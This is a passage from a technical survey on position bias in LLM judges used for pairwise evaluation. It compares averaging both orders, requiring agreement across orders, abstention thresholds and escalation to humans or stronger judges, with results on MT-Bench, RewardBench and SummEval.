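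To test the prediction, Liu and colleagues fitted 18 judges' verdicts with and without a position term, estimating the position effects on one set of questions and the sensitivities on another. For the 15 judges with usable ratios, the loss of sensitivity from ignoring position was very close to 1 − D². They then averaged matched orders and compared the result with a model that included position. The median judge kept 93 percent of its sensitivity, while gemma-3n-E4B kept 71 percent and Llama-4-Scout 54 percent. For most of these judges, averaging probabilities reduced sensitivity only slightly, but for a few it hid much of their ability to tell texts apart.

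The loss can matter when a researcher adds up probabilities over many questions, but not when only the winner of each pair is needed. Suppose system A has d = 1 against system B on two questions and d = −3 on a third. An unbiased judge would give A probabilities of 0.731, 0.731 and 0.047, which average 0.503, so A is narrowly ahead. With b = 2, the order-averaged probabilities are 0.611, 0.611 and 0.138, which average 0.453. A now falls behind, even though it still wins two of the three questions, because averaging has weakened the close results more than the clear one. A researcher can avoid this by averaging the two orders' log-odds for each question and converting the result back into a probability, which gives 0.731 again for the first two.

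Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, prove a related result for judges that rate many items in one prompt, where each rating depends partly on the ratings before it. Shuffling the items and averaging their ratings can give a wrong estimate of the difference between two groups, and making more calls doesn't correct the error. This again happens because the judge's probabilities don't rise linearly with quality.

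A similar problem affects rankings from a Bradley-Terry model, as Cai and colleagues point out. Take three texts with hidden scores of 2, 1 and 0, and a judge with b = 2. After probability averaging, the log-odds are 0.45 both between the first and second texts and between the second and third. Under a Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds between the first and third should be the sum of these, 0.90, but averaging gives 1.05, so no set of scores fits all three values exactly. The texts are still in the right order in this example, but the distances between them are wrong.

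Position bias can also cause researchers who combine several judges to undervalue some of them, because some methods give less weight to judges with low sensitivity, or drop them. On UltraFeedback, a collection of rated chatbot answers, Liu and colleagues found that Mixtral-8x7B ranked 19th of 20 judges in sensitivity when their model ignored position, and 15th when it included position. Its strong position bias had made it look worse at judging quality than it was.

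Log-odds averaging avoids this shrinkage under the model, but it is sensitive to small changes in probabilities near 0 and 1. If text i wins with probability 0.99 from first place and 0.10 from second place, the mean log-odds correspond to a probability of 0.77. If the first probability is 0.999 instead, the result rises to 0.91. Probability averaging gives about 0.55 in both cases. Few judges have probabilities accurate enough to justify such a large difference. When the researcher estimates p from repeated answers, ten identical answers give infinite log-odds, so the estimate needs some adjustment.

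Qian and colleagues found that, for single judges, rankings built only from the winners of order-averaged comparisons sometimes agreed better with people than rankings built from the probabilities. They think this happens because the probabilities for different pairs contradict one another, so including the strength of each preference adds noise.

### Bias that depends on which text comes first

The bias doesn't have to be the same for every pair, because b cancels within each one. What averaging can't remove is a bias that changes when the two texts trade places. Let b_ij be the push towards the first position when text i is there, and b_ji the push when text j is there. The mean log-odds are then

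[(d + b_ij) + (d − b_ji)] / 2 = d + (b_ij − b_ji) / 2

Half the difference between the two biases remains, and it looks exactly like a difference in quality.

For example, suppose a judge favors the first position more strongly when the text there is long. Text i is long and text j is short, with b_ij = 2 and b_ji = 1. The judge considers j slightly better, so d = −0.3. The log-odds that i wins are 1.7 when it is first and −1.3 when it is second. Their mean is 0.2, so averaging selects text i.

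The mistake can't be detected from the two answers alone. A judge that really preferred text i by 0.2 and had a constant bias of 1.5 would produce the same 1.7 and −1.3. Repeating both prompts would only measure those two numbers more precisely. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher needs outside information, such as human ratings or versions of the texts that differ only in length.

Order-averaged verdicts can also form cycles, in which text i beats j, j beats k and k beats i. A judge that gave each text a single score and added a constant position bias couldn't produce a cycle after averaging, apart from random error. Qian and colleagues find cycles among averaged judgments, so a single score per text and a constant bias don't fully explain their judges' answers.

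A pair has only two orders, so one swap covers both. Order effects are harder to average out in longer lists. In *Rotation Is Not Enough*, Yuan and Yuan (2026) had Qwen3.8-27B answer questions with six options and rotated the list so that every option appeared once in each position. The average over the six rotations still contained 13.5 percent of the variation caused by order. A different set of six orders, which also reversed the sequence of the options, reduced that to 5.2 percent.

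### Swapping compared with asking again

Judging a pair in both orders takes two calls, and a second call can help even without the swap because the judge's answers vary between calls. Isolating the effect of the swap therefore requires a comparison with two calls in the same order.

In the model above, suppose text i is better by d = 1 and each call to the judge returns one verdict, drawn independently from the judge's probabilities. The majority verdict decides the result, and a coin toss settles ties. The table shows the probability that this procedure chooses text i.

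| Bias b | One call, random order | Six calls, all in one randomly chosen order | Six calls, new random order each time | Three calls in each order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.731 | 0.876 | 0.876 | 0.876 |
| 0.5 | 0.720 | 0.838 | 0.862 | 0.868 |
| 2 | 0.611 | 0.562 | 0.701 | 0.747 |

Without bias, only the number of calls matters. With a small bias, swapping the order works slightly better than repeating calls in one order. With b = 2, six calls in one order do worse than a single call, because when text i is second, each call picks it with probability only 0.27, and a majority of six picks it with probability of about 0.12.

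Wang and colleagues made this comparison with real judges, using their 80 pairs of Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT answers. Separately from swapping, they also tested asking the judge to explain its view before giving scores, and averaging several sampled sets of scores. When a method used only one order, they picked that order at random and averaged the results of 100 runs. The table gives each judge's accuracy against the human majority.

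| Method | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Scores before explanation, one sample | 52.7% | 44.4% |
| Explanation before scores, one sample | 56.5% | 52.6% |
| Explanation before scores, six samples in one order | 60.9% | 55.6% |
| Explanation before scores, three samples in each order | 62.5% | 58.7% |

The methods in the last two rows cost the same, $6.38 with GPT-4 and $0.34 with ChatGPT. With swapping, accuracy was 1.6 points higher for GPT-4 and 3.1 points higher for ChatGPT, and kappa was 0.04 higher for both. On 80 questions, those accuracy differences amount to about 1.3 and 2.5 questions, which is too small to show that swapping helps.

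From the first row to the last, GPT-4 gained 9.8 points and ChatGPT gained 14.3. Most of those gains came from asking for an explanation first and from taking more samples, rather than from removing position bias.

ChatGPT gained less than one might expect, given that the order had changed most of its verdicts under the original prompt. This may be because averaging recovers only the judge's own preference, d, and ChatGPT's preferences may not have matched people's very well. Asking for an explanation first may also have reduced the bias before the swap. These results are for the 2023 versions of GPT-4 and ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence of how much a current judge would gain.

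The single-order rows would probably look worse if the order had been fixed. With a random order, neither system benefits on average, although individual verdicts remain biased.

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* makes a related comparison, varying the order of the scores in a pointwise rubric. With ten calls per text, a balanced set of orderings and a random set gave almost the same agreement with people. A fixed ordering was clearly worse only for the strongly biased judges, and most of the gain came within about three calls. This fits the calculation for pairs, in which six random orders do nearly as well as an exact balance when the bias is small. With only two calls, random choice uses the same order twice half the time, so using each order once makes more sense.

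### Combining probabilities before choosing a winner

A researcher who has the judge's probabilities for both orders can either choose a winner in each order and combine the two verdicts, or combine the probabilities and then choose one winner. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two methods on 2,985 pairs from RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, and 1,132 MT-Bench pairs on which the human judges all preferred the same answer. The LLM judges wrote a short explanation and then chose the better answer, with a tie allowed in some settings. A correct winner scored 1 point, a tie half a point and a wrong winner nothing.

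| Judge | Possible answers | RewardBench, verdicts combined | RewardBench, probabilities combined | MT-Bench, verdicts combined | MT-Bench, probabilities combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 | 88.4% | 88.6% | 86.3% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 88.1% | 88.4% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 68.9% | 74.2% | 76.2% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 56.7% | 73.1% | 57.5% | 78.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 56.3% | 63.9% | 51.5% | 73.5% |
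| Prometheus-2-7B | 2 | 59.6% | 69.7% | 51.5% | 75.4% |

The smaller judges gained far more than GPT-4o. Mistral-7B scored 51.5 percent on MT-Bench, close to what a judge would score by always giving the same letter, because every pair would then be a flip and count as a tie. But using its probabilities from the same two calls gave the right answer 73.5 percent of the time. The model predicts this when b is larger than d on most pairs. The verdicts then follow position, but the judge still gives the first position a somewhat higher probability when the better text is there.

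For Llama-3.1-8B, combining probabilities rather than verdicts added 16.4 points of accuracy on RewardBench when the prompt let the judge declare a tie, but only 5.3 when it didn't. Accuracy from combined probabilities was about the same under both prompts, so much of the larger gain reflects how badly combined verdicts did with a tie option.

GPT-4o had little to gain partly because its probabilities were almost as extreme as its verdicts. On RewardBench, the standard deviation of its answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.002 when it wrote an explanation first and 0.065 when it did not. If a judge puts nearly all its probability on one answer in each order, averaging probabilities is nearly the same as averaging verdicts. This is likely also true of newer models that reason at length before they answer. For those models, sampling several complete answers in each order may be a better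 way to measure how close the call was than using the probabilities at the end of one answer.

Averaging the probabilities first doesn't always improve accuracy. It lowered Prometheus-2-7B's accuracy on MT-Bench from 43.0 to 33.4 percent when the model gave its verdict without an explanation. Accuracy that far below one half means the judge tended to favor the worse answer, and averaging the probabilities made that tendency affect the verdict on more pairs.

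Accuracy also does not reflect how confident a judge should be. Wang, Zhang and Choi measured the squared difference between the judge's preference, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the human label. A tie gives an error of 0.25 and a wrong winner gives an error of 1, so naming a winner for a disputed pair lowers the expected error only if the choice is right more than 75 percent of the time. For Llama-3.1-8B with three possible answers on RewardBench, combining the probabilities and naming a winner raised the average error from 0.240 to 0.265, despite the large gain in accuracy. Keeping the averaged preference as a number instead of rounding it to a winner lowered the error to between 0.207 and 0.222. Researchers need to keep that number only if they will use the strength of a preference later.

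When a service returns only text, asking for scores can recover part of the lost detail. Wang, Zhang and Choi had Mistral-7B score both answers in each MT-Bench pair from 1 to 9, then combined the scores from the two orders. Using only the scores it wrote out, the model reached 79.3 percent accuracy, compared with 51.5 percent for its combined verdicts. Llama-3.1-8B reached 82.6 percent with scores and 76.2 percent with verdicts. Scores can produce a winner even when the two orders disagree. If one answer leads by three points in the first order and trails by one in the second, it wins on the combined scores, whereas two opposing verdicts would result in a tie.

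### Averaging and the wording of the prompt

Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Fairer Preferences Elicit Improved Human-Aligned Large Language Model Judgments*, tested probability averaging on rankings of summaries. They found that rewording the instruction without changing its meaning could strongly change how often Llama-3 8B picked the first text, and that agreement with people was highest when that rate was near 0.5. Based on this, their method, ZEPO, uses a language model to paraphrase the instruction, runs the judge with each version on unlabeled pairs, and keeps the version whose rate is closest to 0.5. It then repeats the process starting from that version. The search needs no human ratings.

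The table compares ZEPO and probability averaging on News Room, a collection of news summaries rated by people. The figures are Spearman correlations with the human ratings.

| Method | Coherence | Relevance | Informativeness | Fluency | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| ZEPO prompt | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Original prompt, both orders averaged | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
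| ZEPO prompt, both orders averaged | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Averaging the two orders raised the mean correlation from 0.48 to 0.61, more than the improved prompt did alone. Zhou and colleagues didn't compare this with two calls in the same order. However, they read the judge's probabilities directly, so repeating a prompt should return nearly identical probabilities, and the second call could add new information only because the order was different. The gain is therefore better evidence for swapping than the 80-question comparison from 2023, although it comes from one small model from 2024.

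Combining averaging with a prompt chosen for its balanced first-place rate raised the mean further, to 0.64. Informativeness rose from 0.64 to 0.72, relevance didn't change, and fluency fell by 0.01. Averaging already removes most of the position bias, so the prompt has less left to correct.

The judge was still sensitive to wording after averaging. On SummEval coherence, Zhou and colleagues averaged the two orders for a set of paraphrased instructions. This improved the results of the worst prompts and brought the choice rates much closer to 0.5, but the correlation with human judgments still ranged from 0.26 to 0.43 depending on the paraphrase. In the model, swapping the texts cancels b, but a new wording can also change d, the judge's assessment of which text is better. A researcher who averages both orders under a single prompt therefore still needs a good prompt, and judging the pairs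 again with the same wording wouldn't show whether the prompt is good.

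## Requiring both orders to agree

Averaging picks a winner for nearly every pair, including pairs where the judge's choice changes with the order. The stricter tie-on-disagreement rule records a winner only if the judge picks the same text in both orders, and a tie otherwise. It needs no scores or probabilities, so it works with any service that returns text.

### Origin in MT-Bench

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues proposed requiring both orders to agree as the "conservative" way to handle position bias, and they used this rule in their own experiments. They also mentioned a more aggressive option, randomizing the order, which they expected to work over large numbers of comparisons.

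The judges often changed their verdict when the two answers were swapped. When they compared two answers that GPT-3.5 had written to the same question, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65 percent of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46 percent and Claude-v1 on 24 percent. This was a hard test because the answers were similar. GPT-4 was consistent on 99 percent of pairs when it compared GPT-3.5's answers with those of the much weaker LLaMA-13B.

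Zheng and colleagues measured agreement with people in two ways. The first counts ties, including those the rule creates, as a third possible verdict. The second uses only votes where both the LLM judge and the person named a winner. The last column below gives the share of votes the second measure keeps, calculated from the published vote counts. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots.

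| Comparison | Agreement with ties | Agreement without ties | Votes remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and people, MT-Bench first turn | 66% | 85% | 64% |
| Two people, MT-Bench first turn | 63% | 81% | 66% |
| GPT-4 and people, Chatbot Arena | 64% | 87% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 and people, Chatbot Arena | 54% | 83% | 51% |
| Claude and people, Chatbot Arena | 53% | 84% | 48% |

The paper's best-known finding, that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80 percent of the time, comes from the column without ties. The three Arena judges also look similar in that column. Claude is only 3 points behind GPT-4, but its figure covers less than half of the votes.

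The MT-Bench figures also imply that GPT-4 and people often disagreed about which pairs were ties. Among votes where at least one of them called a tie, both did so only about a third of the time.

The rule removes more pairs in some subjects than in others. In the same paper, consistency was 86 percent on maths and coding questions, 42 percent on writing and 36 percent on the humanities. A win rate based only on decided pairs would therefore give maths and coding extra weight. Consistent verdicts in those two subjects weren't always right. In a separate test on ten maths questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials.

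A judge can also become more consistent without becoming more accurate. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65 to 77.5 percent, but its agreement with people stayed about the same.

### Accuracy and coverage

Suppose a judge has to pick a winner and always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and people prefer one text in every pair. Out of 100 pairs, the judge is right in both orders on 60, wrong in both on 15, and picks a different text when the order changes on 25. On each of those 25 pairs, exactly one of its two verdicts is right.

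| Method | Calculation | Accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ordering | (60 + 25/2) / 100 | 72.5% on average | 100% |
| Agreement rule, ties count as errors | 60 / 100 | 60% | 75% |
| Agreement rule, ties earn half credit | (60 + 25/2) / 100 | 72.5% | 75% |
| Agreement rule, decided pairs only | 60 / 75 | 80% | 75% |

The last three rows describe the same verdicts and differ only in how the researcher scores ties. That choice determines whether the rule seems to lower accuracy by 12.5 points, leave it unchanged or raise it by 7.5.

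To see where the 7.5 points come from, let f be the flip rate and a the judge's accuracy on pairs that don't flip. Random ordering has an expected accuracy of (1 − f)a + f/2, so limiting the score to decided pairs raises it by

a − [(1 − f)a + f/2] = f(a − 1/2)

In the example this is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. The gain is positive whenever the judge does better than chance on its consistent pairs, and it grows with the flip rate. A second judge might be right in both orders on 20 pairs, wrong in both on 5, and flip on 75. It would also score 80 percent on its consistent pairs, and the rule would appear to improve it by 22.5 points, but it would name a winner on only a quarter of the pairs.

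Each way of scoring suits a different use. Giving half credit for each tie equals the average result of tossing a coin, and it suits rankings that count a tie as half a win. Counting ties as errors makes sense if a missing verdict is as harmful as a wrong one. Accuracy on decided pairs matters when the researcher can discard the rest, for example when collecting training data, but the researcher also has to report coverage, the share of pairs that were decided.

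The comparison also depends on the baseline. If the researcher shows every pair in one fixed order instead of a random one, the judge in the first example could score from 60 to 85 percent, depending on how often the better text is in the favored position. A gain over a fixed order may therefore reflect how the dataset was arranged.

In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) tested four small open models that fit the assumptions closely. The judges had to choose a winner, and none changed a verdict when the researchers repeated 100 prompts in the same order. Swapping the order of the answers changed each judge's verdict on 32 to 50 percent of 534 pairs from JudgeBench, a set of questions with objectively correct answers. The judges' verdicts in the first order were correct on 60 to 69 percent of the pairs where the verdict stayed the same after the swap, and on 47 to 51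 percent of the pairs where it changed.

Accuracy on flips is almost guaranteed to be low, because the two orders' accuracies on those pairs must add up to 100 percent, as Shaik and colleagues point out. Accuracy on stable pairs is more informative. Under the agreement rule, these judges would leave a third to a half of the pairs undecided and still be wrong on 31 to 40 percent of the rest.

### When people also call ties

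The calculation changes if people can call ties and the researcher requires the judge's verdict to match theirs exactly. A judge that has to pick a winner is wrong on every pair people call a tie, so requiring both orders to agree can now raise the judge's score as well as lower it.

Suppose people call 10 of the 25 flips ties. With random ordering, the judge is wrong on those 10 and right on half of the other 15. The rule gets the 10 ties right and the other 15 wrong, for a net gain of 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 points. In general, the rule raises exact-match agreement when t, the share of flips that people call ties, is greater than (1 − t)/2, which simplifies to t > 1/3.

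This can happen even if people call ties on fewer than a third of all pairs, because judges flip more often on pairs that people consider close, as Brocai and Becker found. On a dataset with no human ties, the rule can't gain anything under exact matching.

### Soumik's tests

Soumik scored judges by exact match on datasets with and without ties. People had labeled 97 of the 400 MT-Bench pairs as ties. Each of the roughly 200 LLMBar pairs has one clearly better answer and a worse one with superficially appealing features. The baseline was a single call in one order, and judges could answer "tie" in every condition.

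| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, agreement rule | Ties on MT-Bench, one order | Ties on MT-Bench, agreement rule | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, agreement rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 4% | 13% | 80.0% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 4% | 17% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 4% | 21% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 24% | 33% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
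| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 3% | 14% | 83.5% | 76.0% |

On MT-Bench, the rule raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people by 4.7 points. The gain was statistically significant on its own, but not after Soumik corrected for testing 20 combinations of judge and method. The other four judges gained between 0.7 and 3.0 points, too little to distinguish from chance with a sample of 400.

Llama's results fit the accounting well. The rule gave Llama 53 more ties than the baseline, corrected 26 wrong results and made 14 right ones wrong. If Llama's first call repeated the baseline verdict, the rule could only change a winner to a tie, so people must have called ties on the 26 corrected pairs and preferred one answer in the other 27. The baseline had been right on 14 of those 27, close to the expected half. People called ties on 49 percent of the 53 pairs, well above the one-third threshold.

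Gemini Flash's ties rose by 34, but 43 pairs changed between right and wrong, so at least a few verdicts must have changed for a reason other than the rule. The judge probably didn't repeat its baseline answers exactly, so some of the 4.7-point gain may be random variation.

On LLMBar, every judge's score fell, by 1.5 to 11.1 points according to Soumik's reported scores, though the text gives the range as 3 to 13. Swapping throws away correct verdicts on clear-cut pairs, and Soumik concludes that it therefore harms judging on adversarial data. But on average it throws away about as many wrong verdicts, and exact matching gives no credit for that. Scores would drop like this on any dataset without human ties, adversarial or not.

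The expected drop in accuracy is half the flip rate, so GPT-4o probably flipped on about 22 percent of the LLMBar pairs and Gemini Flash on about 3 percent. If ties received half credit, the expected change would be zero.

Soumik rejects half credit, arguing that it inflates agreement and that systems using a judge need a definite verdict. But a recorded tie isn't a definite verdict under either scoring method. A system that needs a verdict could toss a coin and score half on average, or use the averaged probabilities and perhaps do better.

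A stronger prompt changed the results more than the rule did. When Soumik asked Claude for step-by-step reasoning and rubric scores, then applied the same rule, Claude's agreement on MT-Bench rose from 58.8 to 69.5 percent and its tie rate fell from 32.8 to 12.5 percent. Soumik attributes the drop in ties to more consistent verdicts across the two orders.

The tie counts suggest that the combined prompt may instead have mainly led Claude to name a winner more often in each call, without making it less sensitive to order. With the basic prompt, Claude called 98 ties in a single order, and requiring both orders to agree raised the total to 131. With a prompt that asked only for step-by-step reasoning, it called 14 ties in a single order. The combined prompt with the agreement rule produced 50. Soumik doesn't report the single-order count for the combined prompt, but if it was also about 14,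 the rule added about 36 ties, close to the 33 it added under the basic prompt. For the other four judges, the tie rate stayed the same or rose slightly under the combined prompt.

Step-by-step reasoning in a single order raised Claude from the 58 percent baseline to 65.2 percent, so most of its total improvement didn't require a second call.

### What a recorded tie means

In the constant-bias model from the previous section, the agreement rule records a tie whenever the bias b is larger in magnitude than the quality difference d, so the size of the position bias is the threshold for calling a tie.

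That threshold varies greatly between judges. The rule would pick a winner only when an unbiased judge's probability of preferring one of the texts is above the threshold. Based on the biases that Zhang and colleagues estimated on SummEval, and ignoring ties that the judge itself declares, the threshold would be about 0.55 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.99 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A tie from Haiku would therefore be very weak evidence that the summaries were equally good.

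The threshold can also make verdicts inconsistent with one another. If three texts have hidden scores of 2, 1 and 0 and b is 1.5, the first ties with the second and the second with the third, but the first beats the third. *TrustJudge* (2025) attributes this kind of inconsistency to ambiguous ties and reduces it by using the judge's probabilities to combine the verdicts.

Two passages can tie even when they differ greatly in quality. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tested four models on how well passages answered search queries. When the models named a winner, they were right at least 85 percent of the time, but they treated "unacceptable" passages as equivalent to the "best" ones in nearly a third of cases. On about three quarters of the tied pairs, the model's confidence was above 0.95 in each order, even though its two verdicts contradicted each other. High confidence in one order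 therefore didn't indicate that the verdict would stay the same when the order was swapped.

If the judge can answer "tie" itself, the rule also merges results that carry different information:

| Verdicts in the two orders | Agreement rule | Lenient version |
|---|---|---|
| X wins, X wins | X wins | X wins |
| X wins, tie | Tie | X wins |
| Tie, tie | Tie | Tie |
| X wins, Y wins | Tie | Unresolved |

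*Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), which studies models that judge edited images, describes the lenient version and notes that the original rule "filters rather than resolves" the instability. One judge in the study, qwen3.5, reversed its verdict on 60.9 percent of pairs when the researchers swapped the order, compared with 10.5 percent when they repeated the same prompt. Under the original rule, that judge would produce a winner on at most 39 percent of pairs.

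Researchers who have the judge's probabilities can learn more from tied pairs. Wang, Zhang and Choi showed this for a different kind of tie, where a judge scores the answers and the researcher keeps only the most likely score for each. Many pairs tied this way, but the mean of all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, still helped show which answer was better.

Averaging probabilities over the two orders also gives a winner on nearly every pair, but it is often only slightly more accurate than a single call. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) compared one call in a random order with the average of both orders for four open judges on three datasets, excluding pairs that humans judged to be ties. Averaging raised accuracy in all 12 comparisons, with a median gain of about 1.2 points and a maximum of 5, for Qwen2.5-7B on RewardBench. Much larger gains from the agreement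 rule therefore probably come from leaving pairs undecided.

### Sending uncertain pairs to people

Instead of discarding the pairs on which a judge contradicts itself, a researcher can ask people to decide them. Wang and colleagues tested this in 2023 on their 80 pairs of Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT answers. The judge gave three sets of scores in each order, and the researchers turned each set into a win, tie or loss for one of the answers. They then calculated the entropy of the six results:

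H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of results in each of the three categories. They call this balanced position diversity entropy. It is 0 if all six results agree, 0.45 if one differs from the other five, 0.69 for three wins and three losses, and 1.10 for two of each result. The entropy rises when the judge disagrees with itself within one order as well as between orders, so it picks up random variation along with position bias.

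The researchers sent the 20 percent of pairs with the highest entropy to three people and used the majority verdict. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 62.5 to 73.8 percent, and ChatGPT's from 58.7 to 71.3 percent.

This gain overstates the benefit of choosing pairs by entropy. The majority verdict replaced the judge's answer on the 16 reviewed pairs and was also the standard for scoring them, so all 16 were correct by definition. GPT-4 had been wrong on 30 of the 80 pairs, so 16 pairs picked at random would have included about six errors, and correcting those would have added 7.5 points. The 16 pairs chosen by entropy included nine errors, and correcting them added 11.3 points. Choosing by entropy therefore accounts for about 3.8 points of the gain, or three pairs.

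On the 64 pairs that people didn't review, GPT-4 was right on 43, or 67 percent. Asking one person instead of three would have cut the gain by about half, if that person matched the majority on 71.7 percent of the reviewed pairs, which was the individual raters' average over all 80.

Still, entropy found errors more efficiently than random selection. With ChatGPT as judge, Wang and colleagues also tested an entropy score based on six results from a single order. The score based on six results across both orders did better, which suggests that swapping the order exposed errors that repeating one prompt missed.

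### Abstaining and using a stronger judge

More recent methods limit how often accepted verdicts may be wrong. An early example, from *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024), accepts a cheap judge's verdict when its confidence is high enough and otherwise passes the pair to a stronger judge. On a subset of Chatbot Arena, it guaranteed over 80 percent agreement with people while deciding almost 80 percent of the pairs. It estimated confidence by simulating several annotators and did not use disagreement between orders.

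Badshah and colleagues base the decision on both orders. They average the probability that a text wins from each position, then calculate the entropy of the result. The judge abstains if the entropy is above a threshold. These invented examples compare the score with the agreement rule:

| Probability that X wins when first | Probability that X wins when second | Average | Entropy | Agreement rule |
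|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.925 | 0.27 | X wins |
| 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.715 | 0.60 | Tie |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.550 | 0.69 | X wins |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.525 | 0.69 | Tie |

The agreement rule accepts the third pair, where the judge barely prefers X, and rejects the second, where the combined evidence for X is stronger. Ranking the pairs by entropy puts the second ahead of the third.

Setting the threshold requires pairs with human labels. For a maximum error rate α, Badshah and colleagues choose the highest threshold at which the accepted pairs satisfy

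errors − α × accepted pairs ≤ −1

With α = 0.1, a threshold that accepts 200 labeled pairs qualifies if no more than 19 of them are wrong, which is one fewer than 10 percent to leave a small safety margin. If new pairs come from the same source as the labeled ones, the expected error rate among accepted verdicts is at most 10 percent. This guarantee applies to the average, so the error rate may be higher for some kinds of question, and the guarantee can fail if the questions change.

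In tests with a 10 percent limit, the actual error rate was between 9.7 and 9.9 percent. Coverage depended heavily on the judge and the dataset. Qwen2.5-7B could decide 25 percent of the MT-Bench pairs and 59 percent of the RewardBench pairs, while Llama-3.1-70B could decide 54 and 94 percent.

Badshah and colleagues also tested simple agreement between the two orders as a measure of confidence. They evaluated each measure by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Entropy did better than agreement in all 12 combinations of judge and dataset. On MT-Bench with Qwen2.5-14B, entropy scored 0.78 and agreement 0.68. Agreement also did not beat the probability from a single call in any of the 12. Agreement is a yes-or-no signal, so it can't rank pairs within the agreeing group, which contains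 many of the errors.

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, studied a system built around JEV, a commercial judge that returns probabilities without written reasoning. JEV judges each pair in both orders, and the system passes the pair to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra if JEV's confidence is too low. On 1,610 pairs from RewardBench and JudgeBench, the system sent 31 percent to GPT-6 Astra and was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone.

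Checking only for disagreement between orders would have missed many of JEV's errors. JEV flipped on 95 of 1,850 pairs, but its accuracy figures imply that it was wrong on about 187 in the first order. Even if every flip was an error in that order, JEV was wrong in both orders on about half of those 187 pairs. Low confidence flagged most of these errors as well as the flips. Among RewardBench pairs with a confidence of at least 0.9, the error rate was 1.8 percent, and only 3 of the 95 flips had a confidence that high. JEV was very different from the passage judges that contradicted themselves with high confidence, so a confidence threshold has to be tested on the judge it will be used with.

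The share of pairs that need a stronger judge also depends on the task. On two new sets of questions where JEV trailed GPT-6 by 14 points, Li and colleagues chose thresholds using 100 labeled pairs from each set. The combined system matched GPT-6's accuracy but had to send 74 percent of the pairs to the stronger judge. JEV's confident verdicts were wrong 7.9 percent of the time when the wrong answer was more elaborately written, compared with 1.5 percent when the better answer was.

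## Results on SummEval and TopicalChat

Liusie and colleagues tested both-order evaluation against human ratings on SummEval, TopicalChat and two other collections. They report a "standard" and a "debiased" result for each judge. Both results use both orders, although readers can easily mistake them for one-order and two-order judging. The debiased result also moves the cut-off at which the first text wins, so the difference between the results measures what threshold correction adds to both-order evaluation, not the benefit of the second order.

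### Design of the experiment

The researchers prompted the judges with two versions of the question. The first was the short template shown earlier with the library article. The second put the label "Passage:" before the source text and asked which summary was more consistent "relative to the passage". To test another quality, they changed only the adjective, and for dialogue they replaced "summary" with "response".

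Each judge compared every pair of candidates in both orders under both prompts. The table shows how many calls this took for one prompt and one quality. WebNLG contains sentences that eight systems generated from structured facts.

| Collection | Source texts | Candidates for each | Comparisons per candidate | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 100 | 16 | 30 | 24,000 |
| TopicalChat | 60 | 6 | 10 | 1,800 |
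| WebNLG | 223 | 8 | 14 | 12,488 |

The fourth collection, of podcast summaries, isn't part of the comparison between standard and debiased results.

The researchers used the rescaled label probabilities to rank the candidates by win ratio. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between these rankings and human ratings, and averaged it over the two prompts.

| | Standard | Debiased |
|---|---|---|
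| Orders judged | Both | Both |
| The first text wins if its probability is above | 0.5 | A cut-off τ, chosen so that each position wins half the time |
| Ranking | Win ratio | Win ratio |

Both versions count each verdict as one win for the chosen text, rather than averaging probabilities. If the judge picks the same text in both orders, that text gets two wins, and if its choice changes with the order, each text gets one. The standard version is therefore the tie-on-disagreement rule with a tie worth half a win.

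The main results do not include a version where the judge sees each pair only once. Liusie and colleagues test that only in a separate comparison that uses fewer calls.

### How both orders can leave every text tied

Suppose a judge always picks the text in the second position. On SummEval, it compares each summary with 15 others in both orders. Each summary wins the 15 comparisons in which it comes second and loses the other 15, so every summary has a win ratio of 0.5. Judging in both orders prevents the bias from favoring any summary, but the verdicts contain no information about quality. With a single random order for each pair, the same judge would rank summaries by how often they came second, which is also uninformative about quality.

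Real judges are less extreme, but a strong bias still leaves few pairs to determine the ranking. The first-place rate, P(A), sets a minimum for the number of flips. A pair with a consistent winner adds one win to each position, while a flip adds two wins to one position and none to the other. The flip rate is therefore at least

|1 − 2P(A)|

At a first-place rate of 0.13, at most 26 percent of pairs have the same winner in both orders. For a TopicalChat context, that is no more than four of the 15 pairs on average.

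### Threshold correction

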